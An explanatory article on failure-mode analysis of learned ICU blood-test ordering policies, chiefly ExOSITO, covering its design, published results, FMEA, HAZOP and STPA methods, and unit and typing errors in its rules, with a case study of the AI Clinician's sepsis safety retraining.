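# Failure-mode analysis of learned clinical decision-support policies before deployment

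## What a learned ICU ordering policy does

A learned ordering policy is software, fitted to past hospital records, that recommends which blood tests a patient in an intensive care unit (ICU) should have next. It is a kind of clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians advice they are free to ignore. Researchers have built similar policies for dosing drugs in sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), managing sedation, and taking patients off ventilators. Before anyone acts on such advice, somebody has to work out how it could hurt a patient. Engineers call this failure-mode analysis. They examine how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did.

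*ExOSITO* (Ji, Amaral and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordering policy well suited to failure-mode analysis. The policy recommends whether or not to order each of ten common blood tests for the coming day. Its code is public, and its parts are separate enough to examine one at a time.

### Too many tests, and too few

*An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) cites an estimate that laboratory results influence up to 70% of diagnoses and treatment decisions. Tests are repeated unnecessarily when several clinicians treating the same patient each order the same one, when recurring orders continue without anyone checking whether the patient still needs them, and when staff repeat a large panel to catch a change in one or two values. Ji and colleagues also attribute the repetition to a sense of responsibility, the peace of mind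 that comes from ruling a condition out, and pressure within medical hierarchies.

Each blood test the policy orders takes blood from the patient. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Big blood savings* reports that staff take 41 mL per ICU patient per day. The scoping review *Avoidable Blood Loss in Critical Care and Patient Blood Management* gives the same average for Western European units, although the studies it covers range from about 10 mL to 377 mL. *What to Do When You Can’t Transfuse*, a 2026 review of care for patients who refuse transfusion, puts the typical loss higher, at 60 mL, which is more than 1% of the body's blood and about as much as the body replaces in a day.

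Most long-stay ICU patients become anaemic, meaning they have too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. It is less clear how much blood tests contribute. In *Evaluation of Hospital-Acquired Anemia and Contributing Factors in ICU Patients*, Koç, Aydoğdu and Suyanı (2026) looked back at 321 patients who had arrived without anaemia. By discharge 35.8% had it, and patients who had more blood drawn had higher odds of it, even after adjustment for length of stay, inflammation and starting haemoglobin. When the outcome was any fall in haemoglobin, the link with the volume drawn was no longer significant after adjustment for inflammation. *Small-Volume Blood Collection Tubes to Reduce Transfusions in Intensive Care* (2023), a randomised trial in 25 Canadian ICUs, tested smaller tubes without changing how tests were ordered, since laboratories discard most of the blood they receive.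 Shah, a physician who summarised the trial, reports no significant difference in transfusions in the primary analysis and a decrease in a prespecified secondary one. Blood sampling probably contributes to anaemia, but illness itself also causes a good deal of it.

Hospitals have already cut testing by cruder means than machine learning. The 2024 review *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit* lists a 30-bed unit that withdrew its routine panels. Routine tests per admission fell from 47.0 to 24.9, the unit saved 794,000 Australian dollars a year, and neither deaths nor length of stay rose. *Transition from routine arterial blood gas testing to indication-based testing* describes another unit, where staff began to require a reason for each blood gas (a test of oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity). Tests per patient-day fell from 2.31 to 1.56.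 ICU mortality was 9.9% before and 10.7% after, a difference well within chance, but with some 2,400 admissions the figures are also compatible with a true rise of three percentage points. Mortality is a coarse measure here, and *Criteria for Routine Laboratory Blood Tests in Patients Hospitalized in Cardiology Departments* argues that it is better to check whether the omitted tests would have changed anyone's treatment.

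Testing too little is harder to study than testing too much, because a test that nobody ordered has no result. *Guidelines for the prescription of standard hematology and biochemistry clinical laboratory tests* quotes estimates that, in medicine in general, tests are overused in 20% of cases and underused in 40%, and links underuse to missed and delayed diagnoses. The clearest example from intensive care is lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. In sepsis, a high value is a warning sign. In *Early lactate measurement is associated with better outcomes in septic patients*, each hour's delay before the first measurement was associated with 4% higher odds of death within 28 days, and each hour's delay before the repeat measurement with 9% higher odds. The delays were not randomly assigned, so differences between patients or wards may explain part of the association.

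A harmful omission occurs when the policy recommends against a test and this delays recognition of a treatable deterioration. One such omission can outweigh the benefit of saving many tubes of blood, so an ordering policy's average saving is a poor measure of its safety.

### Learning from what clinicians did

A policy, in the technical sense, is a rule that turns a patient's recorded state into an action. A learned policy is a rule fitted to data. The data record what clinicians did when following their own habits and judgement, and researchers call that past behaviour the logging policy. Off-policy learning means trying to find a better policy using only those records.

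Much of the earlier work used reinforcement learning, which treats care as a sequence of steps. At each step, the patient is in some state, the clinician takes an action, and the result is a numerical reward and a new state. The algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most total reward. Game-playing programs learn by trying out moves, but nobody would permit this on critically ill patients, so medical researchers use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from historical records. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) trained its policy on 47,144 recorded ICU stays. Another example, often used for comparison, is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system that learned sepsis treatment from ICU data.

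The review *Medical world models* (2026) points out that historical records are confounded by physicians' behaviour, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment. For example, clinicians measure lactate in people who look ill, so lactate tests are associated with deaths in the records. An algorithm that treated this association as causal could learn that the test is harmful.

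A contextual bandit is a one-step relative of reinforcement learning. The algorithm sees the patient's record, picks an action and receives a reward, and the calculation ignores later states. Ji and colleagues chose this form because a blood test doesn't affect a disease directly. It informs a clinician, who then decides what to do, and a model that links tests directly to patient outcomes leaves the clinician out. Their approach doesn't account for how today's order affects tomorrow's, and they list this independence between days among their strong assumptions.

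Both methods need overlap, meaning that clinicians must sometimes have taken the recommended action in similar patients. Ten yes-or-no tests make 1,024 possible orders, and most of them will never have occurred for any given type of patient. If no clinician ever left out the blood gas for a patient on a ventilator with worsening lungs, the records contain no evidence about what happens without it.

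### From four tests to ten

Cheng and colleagues used 6,060 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of critical care records, to learn hourly ordering policies for four tests that matter in sepsis and kidney failure: white cell count, creatinine, urea nitrogen and lactate. Their reward had four components. Three rewarded an order, one if a standard organ failure score had just risen by two points or more, another if a treatment such as antibiotics or dialysis began in the next hour, and the third if the test's forecast value had moved well away from its last measurement. The fourth penalized each order, but less so as more time passed since the previous sample. They kept the components separate rather than summing them, and recommended a test only when ordering looked better than not ordering on every one, with some slack on the penalty. They also added one order at the end of any 24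 hours in which the policy had recommended none.

By Cheng and colleagues' count, the policy recommended 44% fewer white cell counts and 27% fewer lactates than clinicians had ordered for held-out patients. Their counting method favored the policy. When it recommended the same test several times in a row with no clinician's order in between, they counted only the first recommendation, because they could not know how the later ones would have changed if someone had followed it.

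In *Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL*, Chang, Mai and Goldenberg (2019) trained a policy to decide every half hour which of 39 measurements, including vital signs, to take. They first trained a classifier to predict death within 24 hours. The reward for a measurement was the amount by which it moved the classifier's predicted probability towards the true outcome, minus a fixed penalty that was the same for every measurement. The policy picks measurements one by one until it picks "stop", so it doesn't have to choose among all possible combinations at once. From records alone, they estimated that with 31% fewer measurements, the policy could obtain as much information as clinicians did.

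In one of their side results, taking every measurement did not give the highest score, which they attribute to some measurements confusing the classifier. This kind of reward values a test by how much it helps a mortality model, which differs from how much it helps a doctor. In 2024 Ji, Goldenberg and Krishnan repeated the approach with newer learning methods. Ji and colleagues later reported that this work found no significant differences between the resulting policies, and they blamed the limits of the logging policy and the use of mortality as the only reward. They designed ExOSITO to address both problems.

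### Inside ExOSITO

In use, the system works in three steps.

1. It reads the patient's last 48 hours as a grid with one row per hour and, for the American data, 71 columns: laboratory values, vital signs, and treatments such as dialysis or drugs that raise blood pressure. Average values fill the gaps.
2. A forecast model predicts the same 71 columns for the next 24 hours. It is a PatchTST, a neural network that cuts a time series into short segments and learns how they relate. The authors included it because clinicians told them that they order tests with the patient's likely course in mind.
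3. A second network, the policy proper, takes the 48 observed and 24 predicted hours together and produces ten numbers between 0 and 1. Anything above 0.5 means "order this test".

The ten tests are the complete blood count, electrolytes, calcium profile, INR (a clotting test), liver profile, lactate, arterial blood gas, creatinine, troponin and creatine kinase. Ji and colleagues call the system explainable because the clinician can see the forecast beside the recommendation. For example, an order for a blood count might come with a predicted fall in haemoglobin.

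Training needs a definition of a good order, and the records contain none. The authors wrote one themselves, beginning with some forty rules agreed with senior ICU physicians. If haemoglobin is below 7, order a blood count and an INR. If the patient has had dialysis, order a calcium profile. For each patient the rules give a minimum set of tests, and any test in it is a rule-required test. Adding whatever the clinicians actually ordered gives a maximum set. The utility function, the formula that the policy is trained to maximise, then scores an order *t* for a patient *x*:

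g(t, x) = ΔX(t, x) − β₁·Lb(t, x) − β₂·C(t)

ΔX represents the information a test provides. For each ordered test, it takes the gap between the average value over the past 48 hours and the predicted average for the next 24, then adds the change in the highest or lowest value, whichever change is larger. A test scores highest when its value is forecast to change most. Because the score depends on this forecast, a test that would have revealed a deterioration scores low if the forecast model misses that deterioration.

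Lb penalises departures from the minimum and maximum sets, but only for tests on which the two sets agree. If a patient's haemoglobin is 6.5, for example, the blood count is in the minimum set and therefore also in the maximum set, so omitting it incurs the penalty. Ordering troponin also incurs the penalty if no rule required it and no clinician ordered it. When a clinician ordered a test on judgement alone, such as a lactate that no rule requires, the sets disagree. Lb is then zero whether or not the policy orders the test, and the decision depends on information and cost.

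C is the cost of the order as a fraction of the price of all ten tests, since each test has a weight based on its price and the ten weights add up to 1. The multipliers β₁ and β₂ set how much rules and cost count against information. Ji and colleagues tried values from 0 to 100 in training and set both to 1 for the final scoring.

Left to itself, a policy that maximises g may wander into orders no clinician ever placed, where the records offer no support. To prevent this the authors trained another network to estimate the propensity of an order, meaning how likely clinicians were to place exactly that order for such a patient. The policy may then recommend only orders whose estimated propensity f̂ reaches a threshold ε:

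f̂(π(x), x) ≥ ε

π(x) is the order that the policy recommends for patient *x*. The threshold is the 5th percentile of propensity in the training data, so a recommendation must be more typical than the least typical 5% of real orders. During training, the constraint becomes a penalty with an adjustable weight. The penalty's sign appears to be reversed in the printed objective, which would favour unusual orders if taken literally. Anyone rebuilding ExOSITO from the paper should check the sign.

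### Results, and the omissions that remain

Ji and colleagues trained and tested the system separately on 57,212 ICU stays in MIMIC-IV, from a Boston hospital, and 32,216 in HiRID, from a Swiss one. They held back a fifth of each dataset for testing. The table gives averages per daily order. "Missed" is the number of rule-required tests left out, and the last row shows a policy that orders only the minimum set.

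| Policy | MIMIC-IV cost | MIMIC-IV missed | MIMIC-IV ΔX | HiRID cost | HiRID missed | HiRID ΔX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.67 | 1.24 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ExOSITO | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.01 |
| ExOSITO without the propensity constraint | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| Rules only | 0.62 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.62 |

ExOSITO reduces cost only slightly, by 1% to 2% on MIMIC-IV (Boston) and about 5% on HiRID (Switzerland). It mainly changes which tests are ordered. It misses roughly half as many rule-required tests as the physicians did, but it adds 0.49 tests per order on MIMIC-IV and 0.39 on HiRID that the rules did not require and the physicians did not order. The physicians have no such extra tests by construction, since their own orders define the maximum set.

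Some of the improvement on missed tests is also built into the comparison, because the policy was penalized in training for breaking these rules and the physicians had never agreed to follow them. Ji and colleagues also attribute some of the physicians' apparent misses to timing discrepancies and to the ends of stays.

Removing the propensity constraint halves the missed tests again on MIMIC-IV, to 0.34, but raises cost to 0.80. A policy held close to past practice seems to repeat some of its omissions. The authors still prefer the constrained version, reporting about 12% higher total utility, but the averages in the table do not support that claim. With both multipliers at 1, and unrequested tests counted as part of Lb, utility on MIMIC-IV is −1.50 for physicians, −1.40 for ExOSITO and −1.42 without the constraint. On HiRID the figures are −0.57, −0.40 and −0.11, so the unconstrained policy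 does better there.

The rules-only row does better still on this measure, at −0.25 and +0.27. Ji and colleagues treat the rules as privileged information, available in training but not in use, apparently because a rule can depend on a patient's values from the following day. A checklist running on live data would miss some of those cases, so this result does not show that a printed checklist would beat the network. The number of cases it would miss is unknown and matters to a hospital choosing between the two.

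The main results also come from heavily tested patients, who had at least ten test results in the past 48 hours and five in the next 24. On MIMIC-IV, the policy's advantage over physicians grew when the requirement was relaxed to a single test in 48 hours, which is closer to ordinary conditions. The policy missed 0.22 tests against the physicians' 1.12, at a cost of 0.28 against 0.33.

Ji and colleagues write in the abstract that the policy reduces costs "without omitting any vital lab orders", and they kept the phrase in the version published in June 2025. On the natural reading, their own figures contradict this. A rate of 0.67 means that the policy leaves out about two rule-required tests for every three daily orders, and an appendix describes this quantity as the essential tests that an order misses. "Vital" may refer to a narrower group of tests, but the paper does not define one.

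The 0.67 can't be read as a count of injuries, because many of the rules are cautious (any patient on antibiotics gets a blood count, for example) and a day's delay will often change nothing. It is also an average, so it hides which tests the policy drops and for whom. A policy that skipped calcium in stable patients could score 0.67, and so could one that skipped lactate in patients going into shock. No figure in the table measures what happened to a patient, or even whether a clinician found an order useful. The authors cite the lack of such measures in the records as one reason they did not attempt off-policy evaluation, the estimation of a new policy's performance from old records.

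*Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests policies that choose one of six laboratory panels for ICU patients who may be about to develop sepsis. The closest thing to a learned ordering policy that has been used with real patients is the tool in *SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2025), which predicts when a repeat blood count will be stable and shows the clinician an alert. In a randomised pilot across 9,270 admissions at two hospitals, clinicians who saw the alert obtained 1.54 blood counts in the next 52 hours, against 1.82 in the comparison group, a 15% reduction with no adverse effect on the secondary safety outcomes. The tool covered only one test, and *Impact of a Machine Learning-Driven Smartalert on Repetitive Inpatient Lab Ordering* reports that the deployment excluded ICU patients.

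ExOSITO has had no such trial. Ji and colleagues say in their paper that they will run it silently in ICUs, gather clinicians' feedback, compare the system with rule-based decision support and systematically analyse how it might fail. As of December 2026, they do not appear to have published any of this work.

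## Methods for listing what can go wrong

Ji and colleagues left ExOSITO's failure analysis for later work, so a hospital that wanted to try the policy would have to do its own. Safety engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to examine a system part by part, hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) to examine what passes between the parts, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to examine the decisions that control the process. All three require distinguishing a failure from its cause, its effect and the danger it creates.

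A failure mode is a specific way a component can fail to do what it should. Suppose ExOSITO's forecast model predicts a steady haemoglobin for a patient who is bleeding internally. The wrong forecast is the failure mode. Its cause might be that the training records contained few such bleeds, and its effect is that the policy leaves out the blood count. The hazard is the resulting state of the whole care system, in which a patient is bleeding and the ward has no test on order that would reveal it. A hazard doesn't always end in harm, because a nurse may notice the falling blood pressure or the bleeding may stop.

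Whether an event counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of analysis. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, reproduce an example from the car industry. A bent part inside a window motor makes the switching system connect the wrong coils, so the motor turns too slowly. The wrong connection is the failure mode in an analysis of the switching system, but a cause in an analysis of the whole motor. Similarly, a missing blood count is an effect when a team analyses the forecast model and a failure mode when it analyses the policy. A team has to agree on the level before it starts, or its members will enter the same event in different columns.

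### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US armed forces formalised FMEA in 1949, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out the usual steps.

1. Choose a process, normally a high-risk one.
2. Assemble a team from several professions.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart, and list the failures that could occur at each step, with their causes and effects.
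4. Score each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, for probability of occurrence and for difficulty of detection. Multiply the scores to get the risk priority number.
5. Recommend changes that would remove or reduce the risks.

For software, the team can list components instead of steps. The method works well when people know the parts and have seen them fail. Younus and colleagues note that it becomes speculative for new technology with no failure history and tends to overlook interactions between components. Both limits apply to a learned ordering policy, which is new and has components that interact heavily.

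Shebl and colleagues tested how far hospitals can trust failure-mode analysis. Two teams from the same English hospital trust separately analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists. Three years of incident reports included 22 within the scope of the analysis. The teams had foreseen the types of failure in 13 of these. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

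Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything. Still, the teams overlooked the case in which nobody did anything, and that gap matters for an ordering policy because its most dangerous failure is also an omission. The teams may have missed this case because a flowchart shows what people do. Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams draw on sources besides their own experience, and incident reports are an obvious one.

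Lack of time can also limit these methods. In the hospital trial described in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's and adolescents' service proposed 19 analyses over six months and finished eight. They dropped seven because the participants had no time.

### What the priority number hides

Suppose a team scores two of ExOSITO's possible failures. Leaving out a lactate test for a patient going into shock gets 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection. Ordering an unneeded creatine kinase test gets 3, 6 and 5. Multiplying the scores gives 90 for both, although the first failure could kill the patient and the second wastes a little blood and money.

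Multiplying these scores is wrong because they are ordinal, which means they give an order without fixing the distance between steps. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. The team could equally well have numbered the ten severity steps 1, 2, 4, 8, doubling each time, which would make step 3 worth 4 and step 9 worth 256. The order of severity stays the same, but the products become 120 for the creatine kinase test and 2,560 for the lactate, so the ranking depends too heavily on an arbitrary choice of labels to deserve much weight.

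Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier engineering work, list further oddities. Only 120 different products are possible between 1 and 1,000, and some of them, such as 60 and 72, can each arise from 24 combinations of scores. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8. If severity rises by one point in each case, the products become 256 and 216, so the less severe failure ranks higher.

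Raters also disagree about the scores. In the lung radiotherapy study *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff differed by more than five points on at least one score for 17 of 34 failure modes. Averaging hides this disagreement. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, individual raters produced priority numbers as high as 320, but the highest average was 207 in one group and 142 in a larger one.

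A defender of the number can answer that it only sorts a list for discussion, and that teams already review every failure with a severity of 8 or more, whatever its product. That review would include the lactate failure. Teams can also sort by severity first and use the other scores only to break ties. The lung radiotherapy study tried this by subtracting 1 from each score and writing the results side by side as the digits of one number, severity first. An unnecessary breathing-coaching decision, scored 5, 8 and 10, had ranked above an overridden dose-check failure, scored 9, 4 and 10, by 400 to 360. Under the new method, the dose-check failure ranked higher, by 839 to 479. The drawback is that a very rare severe failure always ranks above a common, moderately severe one.

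In 2019, the car industry replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores with a lookup table called Action Priority, which gives most weight to severity and least to detection. Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026), in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, compared Action Priority with the traditional method, including the severity safeguard, on 63 failure modes that nine physicists had scored. In their main analysis, the traditional method flagged 30 modes and Action Priority flagged seven, all among those 30.

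Rangel and colleagues favour the new Action Priority table as quicker and less sensitive to differences in scoring. Their own totals cast doubt on the second advantage. Action Priority flagged eight modes when they used average scores, 38 when they used the worst score anyone gave, and seven when they combined the highest severity with the lowest occurrence. The traditional method flagged 24, 30 and 30. In the main analysis, Action Priority also put 11 of the 12 modes with a severity of 9 in its lowest category. One of these was treating a patient with a seriously wrong version of the plan. The traditional method had given that mode the same score, 72, as a collision between machine parts, and Action Priority also put both in the same category.

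For a learned policy, the occurrence score is mostly a guess, because nobody has used the policy yet. It makes more sense to keep severity in its own column and test every failure that could kill or seriously injure a patient, however rare it seems. Rangel and colleagues also suggest a fourth score for how many patients a failure affects. This would suit software well, since a wrong threshold can affect every patient until somebody finds it, while a clinician's slip affects one.

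### Hazard and operability studies

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for process plants, mainly to find what could go wrong with the flow through each pipe. A team divides the design into sections, writes down what should pass through each one, and applies a fixed set of guide words to that description. Each guide word suggests a deviation, and the team asks what could cause it, what it would lead to and what already guards against it.

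In ExOSITO, one such flow is the predicted haemoglobin that passes from the forecast model to the policy network. The intention is to deliver 24 hourly values, for the right patient, in the unit the policy learned from. The guide words then produce questions such as these:

- **No:** What does the policy do if the forecast is missing? Does it stop, or does it treat the blanks as zeros?
- **More:** What if the predicted values are too high, so that a dangerous fall looks mild?
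- **Late:** What if the forecast rests on results from last night, because the laboratory link was down this morning?
- **Wrong:** What if the values belong to another patient, or arrive in grams per litre when the policy expects grams per decilitre?

The guide words make the team consider absence and delay at every connection, so HAZOP is less likely than a brainstorm to miss an omission. It still depends on the team drawing the right connections. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp point out in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (2026) that HAZOP doesn't explicitly model feedback loops, or how clinicians interpret an explanation and come to trust a system.

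### System-theoretic process analysis

Teams use STPA to find accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. The team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, such as harm to a patient, and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a control structure, which is a diagram showing who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. In the control structure for ExOSITO, the policy advises the clinician, the clinician orders tests, the laboratory returns results, and the results feed the next day's forecast.

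Next, the team examines each instruction for four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Unsafe control action | Example from a test-ordering policy |
|---|---|
| Not giving an action that the patient needs | The policy doesn't recommend a lactate for a patient going into shock |
| Giving an action that creates a hazard | The policy recommends a full set of tests for a stable patient who is already anaemic |
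| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The policy schedules a lactate for tomorrow when the patient needs one tonight |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | The policy drops troponin after one result, when the diagnosis needs a series |

Finally, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. In ExOSITO, one omission could lead to another. If the policy leaves out lactate for two days and the clinician agrees, the 48-hour record contains no lactate result. Average values fill the gap and the next forecast starts from those, so the evidence that might have corrected the omission is missing. Because no component has broken, an analyst who checked the records, the forecast model and the policy separately could easily miss this problem.

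Hagiwara and colleagues applied STPA to software that helps clinicians diagnose disease from medical data. They identified hazards such as excessive reliance on the software, unjustified distrust of it, and inconsistent or unclear explanations, and wrote a constraint for each. Several constraints only restate the hazard as a prohibition, for example that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. A hospital can't test that constraint until somebody specifies how often clinicians should catch wrong advice. The study also left out faults in the data and the algorithm, which a team would have to cover by other means.

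The methods suit different kinds of failure. FMEA is good at finding a defective component, such as a mistyped rule. HAZOP is good at finding a mismatch between components that are each correct, such as a laboratory and a rule that use different units. STPA is better suited to anticipating that a clinician will stop thinking about lactate because the advice has been sound for months. Much less is known about how consistently different teams apply HAZOP and STPA to clinical AI than about how consistently they apply FMEA. HAZOP and STPA both start from a diagram that the analysts draw themselves, so teams using them probably have some of the same disagreements that Shebl and colleagues found with FMEA.

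### A hazard table for ExOSITO

The table below combines the three methods. Its entries are possible failures to test for, and most follow from the published design. "Missed deterioration" means a treatable decline goes unrecognised because nobody ordered the test. "Needless sampling" means a patient loses blood for no benefit.

| Part | Failure mode | Possible cause | Effect | Hazard | First check |
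|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | A false result enters the patient's record | Contaminated sample | The forecast starts from the wrong level | Missed deterioration | Insert false results and see which orders change |
| Records | A missing lactate looks like a typical one | Average values fill the gaps | The policy omits lactate | Missed deterioration | Hide known high lactates and rerun the policy |
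| Forecast model | It predicts steady haemoglobin during a bleed | Few bleeds in the training data | The policy omits the blood count | Missed deterioration | Measure forecast error in bleeding patients alone |
| Rules | The phosphate rule fires for almost everyone | "Less than" typed as "greater than" | The rules require a calcium profile every day | Needless sampling | Count how often the rule fires |
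| Rules | The creatinine rule never fires | Threshold in µmol/L, records in mg/dL | The rule requires no blood gas, electrolytes or calcium profile in kidney failure | Missed deterioration | Run an invented patient with kidney failure |
| Rules | The calcium rule always fires | Threshold in mmol/L, records in mg/dL | The rules require a calcium profile for everyone | Needless sampling | Run an invented patient with normal calcium |
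| Utility function | A dangerous but steady value earns little for information | The formula rewards change | The policy drops repeat lactates in persistent shock | Missed deterioration | Examine orders for patients with high, flat lactate |
| Display | A forecast looks like a measurement | Same line style, no range of uncertainty | The clinician thinks the value is known | Missed deterioration | Ask users which values came from the laboratory |
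| Clinician | The clinician accepts "do not order" unchecked | Heavy workload, long run of good advice | The omission stands | Missed deterioration | Plant wrong advice in simulated cases |
| Policy and clinician | A series of tests ends after one day | The policy treats each day separately | A later troponin rise goes unmeasured | Missed deterioration | Replay patients who needed repeated troponin |

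The entries about the rules are worth examining closely because anyone can check them against the list in Ji and colleagues' appendix.

### Typing errors and mixed units in the rules

The phosphate rule, as printed, requires a calcium profile when phosphate is "greater than 0.6 or greater than 1.8". The second condition is redundant because any value above 1.8 is also above 0.6. The first is almost certainly a misprint for "less than 0.6". Normal phosphate is roughly 0.8 to 1.5 mmol/L, so the printed rule would require a calcium profile for nearly every patient.

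Other thresholds make sense only in particular units. American hospitals usually report creatinine, calcium, phosphate and bilirubin in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while many other countries use millimoles or micromoles per litre. Ji and colleagues applied the rules to records from Boston and Switzerland. The next table shows what would happen if someone applied the printed thresholds to American records without converting the units.

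| Printed threshold | Unit it fits | Result on unconverted American records |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine above 150, or a rise of 50 | µmol/L | Never fires: 150 µmol/L is about 1.7 mg/dL |
| Calcium above 3 or below 2 | mmol/L | Always fires: a normal value is about 9 mg/dL |
| Phosphate above 0.6 or above 1.8 | mmol/L | Fires for almost everyone, even with the typing error corrected: normal is about 2.5 to 4.5 mg/dL |
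| Magnesium above 0.8 | mmol/L | Fires for almost everyone: normal is about 2 mg/dL |
| Bilirubin above 50 | µmol/L | Almost never fires: 50 µmol/L is about 2.9 mg/dL |
| Haemoglobin below 7 | g/dL | Works as intended, but would never fire on records kept in g/L |
| Platelets below 30 or above 600,000 | Thousands per µL for the lower limit, single cells per µL for the upper | The upper limit never fires if the records count in thousands |

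No single unit convention makes the whole list correct. The haemoglobin threshold follows American usage, but the creatinine threshold doesn't, and the platelet rule mixes two units in one line. The magnesium threshold is doubtful even in mmol/L, because 0.8 lies within the normal range. The sodium, potassium and pH rules are safe under either convention, because sodium and potassium have the same numerical values in both systems and pH has no unit.

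This does not show that ExOSITO contains the error. Ji and colleagues mention merging Fahrenheit and Celsius temperatures but do not describe converting laboratory units. The code may still convert them, or the rules may be correct but miscopied in the appendix.

The published results don't settle the question. A policy that orders only what the rules require costs 0.62 in Boston and 0.35 in Switzerland. Rules that always fire in American units would raise the Boston figure, but not by enough to explain the whole gap. If Ji and colleagues list their prices in the same order as their tests, the calcium profile is about 12% of the total price, so requiring it for every patient in Boston and for none in Switzerland would account for 0.12 of the 0.27 difference. Rules that never fire would lower the Boston figure. Differences in patients and treatments may explain much of the rest.

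A better test is to measure the share of patient-days on which each rule fires at each hospital. A clinician can estimate this share beforehand, and a rule that fires on 0% or 100% of days needs an explanation. The team should also write the unit beside every threshold and test the rules on invented patients whose values lie just above and just below it. These checks take a few hours and need no new patient data.

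They matter because the usual evaluation wouldn't reveal the mistake. Ji and colleagues count missed tests with the same rules they use in training. If the creatinine rule never fires, omitting the tests it should have required doesn't count as a miss, and the policy scores better than it should. In FMEA terms, the failure would get the worst possible detection score.

Ji and colleagues examined how wrong rules affect the policy. When they deleted every rule for three randomly chosen tests, which is equivalent to those rules never firing, the policy ordered those tests about 9% less often. When they instead made the rules copy clinicians' orders for the three tests, orders for those tests rose by 37% and orders for the other tests fell by 23%. An error in the rules for one test can therefore change the orders for others, which a table with one row per fault would not show.

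Without any rules, the policy favoured cheap tests such as creatinine and avoided blood gases, INR and troponin. It missed about 56% more rule-required tests at the same cost. The paper discusses human errors that make rules either too strict or too lax. A unit error would do both at once, because the creatinine and bilirubin rules would stop firing while the calcium and magnesium rules fired constantly. The paper didn't test that combination.

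### Four hazards in the AI Clinician

In an early case study, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) analysed the hazards of a policy and then retrained it. The policy, called the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The researchers followed AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components. They drew on clinical experts and the existing literature to identify four hazards: giving too little or too much of each treatment.

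The table shows how often clinicians in the historical records took the hazardous action when the patient's condition made it possible. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to whether the patient has enough fluid. Both pressures are in mmHg.

| Hazardous action | Patient's condition | Decision points with this condition | Clinicians took the action |
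|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Blood pressure 55 or less, central venous pressure 5 or less | 661 | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Blood pressure 75 or more, central venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | 9,409 | 37% |

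Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made one of these hazardous choices 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician did so 20,079 times. Festor and colleagues then retrained the AI Clinician, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a recorded decision matched one of the hazards. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The retrained policy made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12% fewer than the clinicians.

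The improvement is modest, and the counts come from the same data that the researchers used for training. The definitions rely only on recorded values, so a simple filter could have blocked all 18,929 recommendations. A penalty allows exceptions, which may be right for some patients. But Festor and colleagues didn't assess what happened to patients after safe or unsafe decisions, so nobody can tell from the counts whether the remaining exceptions were good ones.

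With the safety constraints, the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with about 0 for the clinicians. Festor and colleagues conclude that the constraints didn't substantially impair performance. The two estimates can't support this conclusion or its opposite because they are based on different reward functions. A policy that still makes some penalised choices will score lower under the harsher reward even if its recommendations haven't changed. A fair comparison would score both policies with the original reward and report the hazard counts separately.

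Doctors also disagree about the thresholds, such as what blood pressure counts as too low, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison over a range of cut-offs. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous choices than clinicians for three of the hazards. It did not differ significantly from them in withholding fluid from patients with low blood pressure and low central venous pressure.

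However, varying the cut-off doesn't show that the choices were mistakes. Clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases, and did so more often when the patient had less organ failure and a lower lactate. They may have tolerated a low reading in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably dying and receiving comfort care, despite the researchers' efforts to exclude them. Others may have had a brain haemorrhage with narrowed arteries, for which doctors sometimes raise blood pressure deliberately. The records don't reliably contain the reason for a decision, so the same label can cover both errors and good care.

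### Hazards that nobody listed

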